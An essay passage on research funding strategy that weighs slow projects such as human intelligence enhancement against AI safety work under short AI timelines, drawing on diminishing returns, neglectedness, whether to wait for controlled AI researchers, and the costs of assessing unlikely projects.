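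Benson-Tilsen argues in the *FAQ* that nobody has time to compare every possible cause, so each funder reasonably picks the one that seems most important. If they all conclude that AI is coming soon, they all fund work that will produce results soon, and slow work gets almost nothing even if they are right about AI. He asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation, or the third working to speed up human intelligence enhancement.

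The argument relies on diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people in a field adds the same amount of value. One more person then adds value in proportion to the field's importance divided by its size. If AI safety is nine times as important as enhancement and has a thousand times as many people, the next person would achieve about 110 times as much in enhancement as in AI safety. They would still achieve more in enhancement if it were only a five-hundredth as important as AI safety.

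The same assumption would make almost any field with three people in it look like a good use of extra effort. But projects often need a minimum size before they achieve anything, and three people may be too few to bring a medical technology to patients. The count of three also leaves out the many biologists who already work on stem cells, fertility and the genetics of disease for other reasons. Benson-Tilsen counts their progress as an advantage because it brings the technology closer, but it also means that much of the work will happen without new funders.

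It is also unclear whether short timelines keep the money away. One commenter thinks they have almost no effect, because laws and stigma would block enhancement anyway. Benson-Tilsen answers that tens of people have told him short timelines are a main reason they doubt enhancement would help. Both could be right, since the people he talks to probably worry about AI much more than most funders of biology do. If so, changing their minds would release some money, but laws and stigma would remain the larger obstacle.

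Nobody has measured how the money and people are divided. Benson-Tilsen says the overall portfolio isn't written down anywhere, Ord says he can't tell whether the AI safety community is hedging or betting, and Delaney thinks the division would be worth analysing. A reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of Taylor and MacAskill's note, has the impression that people neglect medium and long timelines. A list of major grants sorted by the year in which each should pay off would be better evidence than these impressions. A single large funder can avoid the problem by dividing its own budget.

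Even a badly neglected field may not deserve more funding, because people may have avoided it after finding it unpromising or morally wrong. Ord, who defends slow projects in general, cites the near-absence of genetic enhancement as evidence that moral norms can stop researchers from doing what they are able to do. A funder who agrees with the norm against genetic enhancement can accept everything Benson-Tilsen says about portfolios and still spend the money on a treaty or a new research field.

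### Whether to wait for better AI

One reason to postpone slow projects is that, if AI arrives late, somebody will probably have much better AI to work with in the meantime. Taylor and MacAskill think that on longer timelines there may be a period when people can hire reliably controlled AI researchers of human ability. A funder could employ as many as it could afford, all equally skilled, without recruiting or training them, so money saved now might buy far more research later.

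How much a project loses by waiting depends on which parts AI can speed up. Suppose that five years from now AI does laboratory research five times as fast as people do today. AI could then do five years of today's work in one year, so doing that work now would bring the finish forward by only one year. If half of the five years is spent waiting for cells and animals to grow, which AI can't speed up, doing the work now would bring the finish forward by three years. The time it takes to raise children, earn trust or rise through a government department doesn't shrink at all. Forethought's note makes the general point that people can't postpone all long-term work without losing something.

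There may also be no such period. One of Ord's marks of transformative AI is that it doubles the global rate of technological progress, and an AI that made research in many fields five times faster would probably do that. Anyone who plans to leave the work to that AI is assuming that it will be safe and that its owners will let the project use it. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks making AI safe is extremely hard, has no reason to assume either.

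He appeals to regret instead, writing that in ten years people will wish they had started in 2026, as he wishes he had started a decade ago. Ord warns against this kind of reasoning in the opposite case, where someone spends years on a project that AI makes obsolete. That person will feel foolish, Ord says, but may still have made the right decision given what they knew. Someone who reasonably put off a slow project may also have made the right decision, even if they later wish they had started sooner.

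### What it costs to consider remote possibilities

Assessing unlikely technologies takes time that people could spend on likely ones. Suppose there are 200 candidates, 4 of them deserve funding, and a fair assessment of each takes two weeks. Assessing them all would take one person 400 weeks, or about eight years. That would be a bad use of one person's career, but a group of 3,000 people could do it with less than 0.3 percent of their work for a year.

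Mistaken approvals could cost more than the assessments. If the assessors recognise all 4 good projects but also approve a tenth of the 196 bad ones, about 20 of the 24 projects they recommend will be bad. Each good project then has to repay the cost of five failures as well as its own. A funder can afford this if failures are cheap and successes are large, as with early research grants, but not if every project needs a billion dollars before anyone can tell whether it works. Funders should therefore pay first for the experiment most likely to show that an idea is bad.
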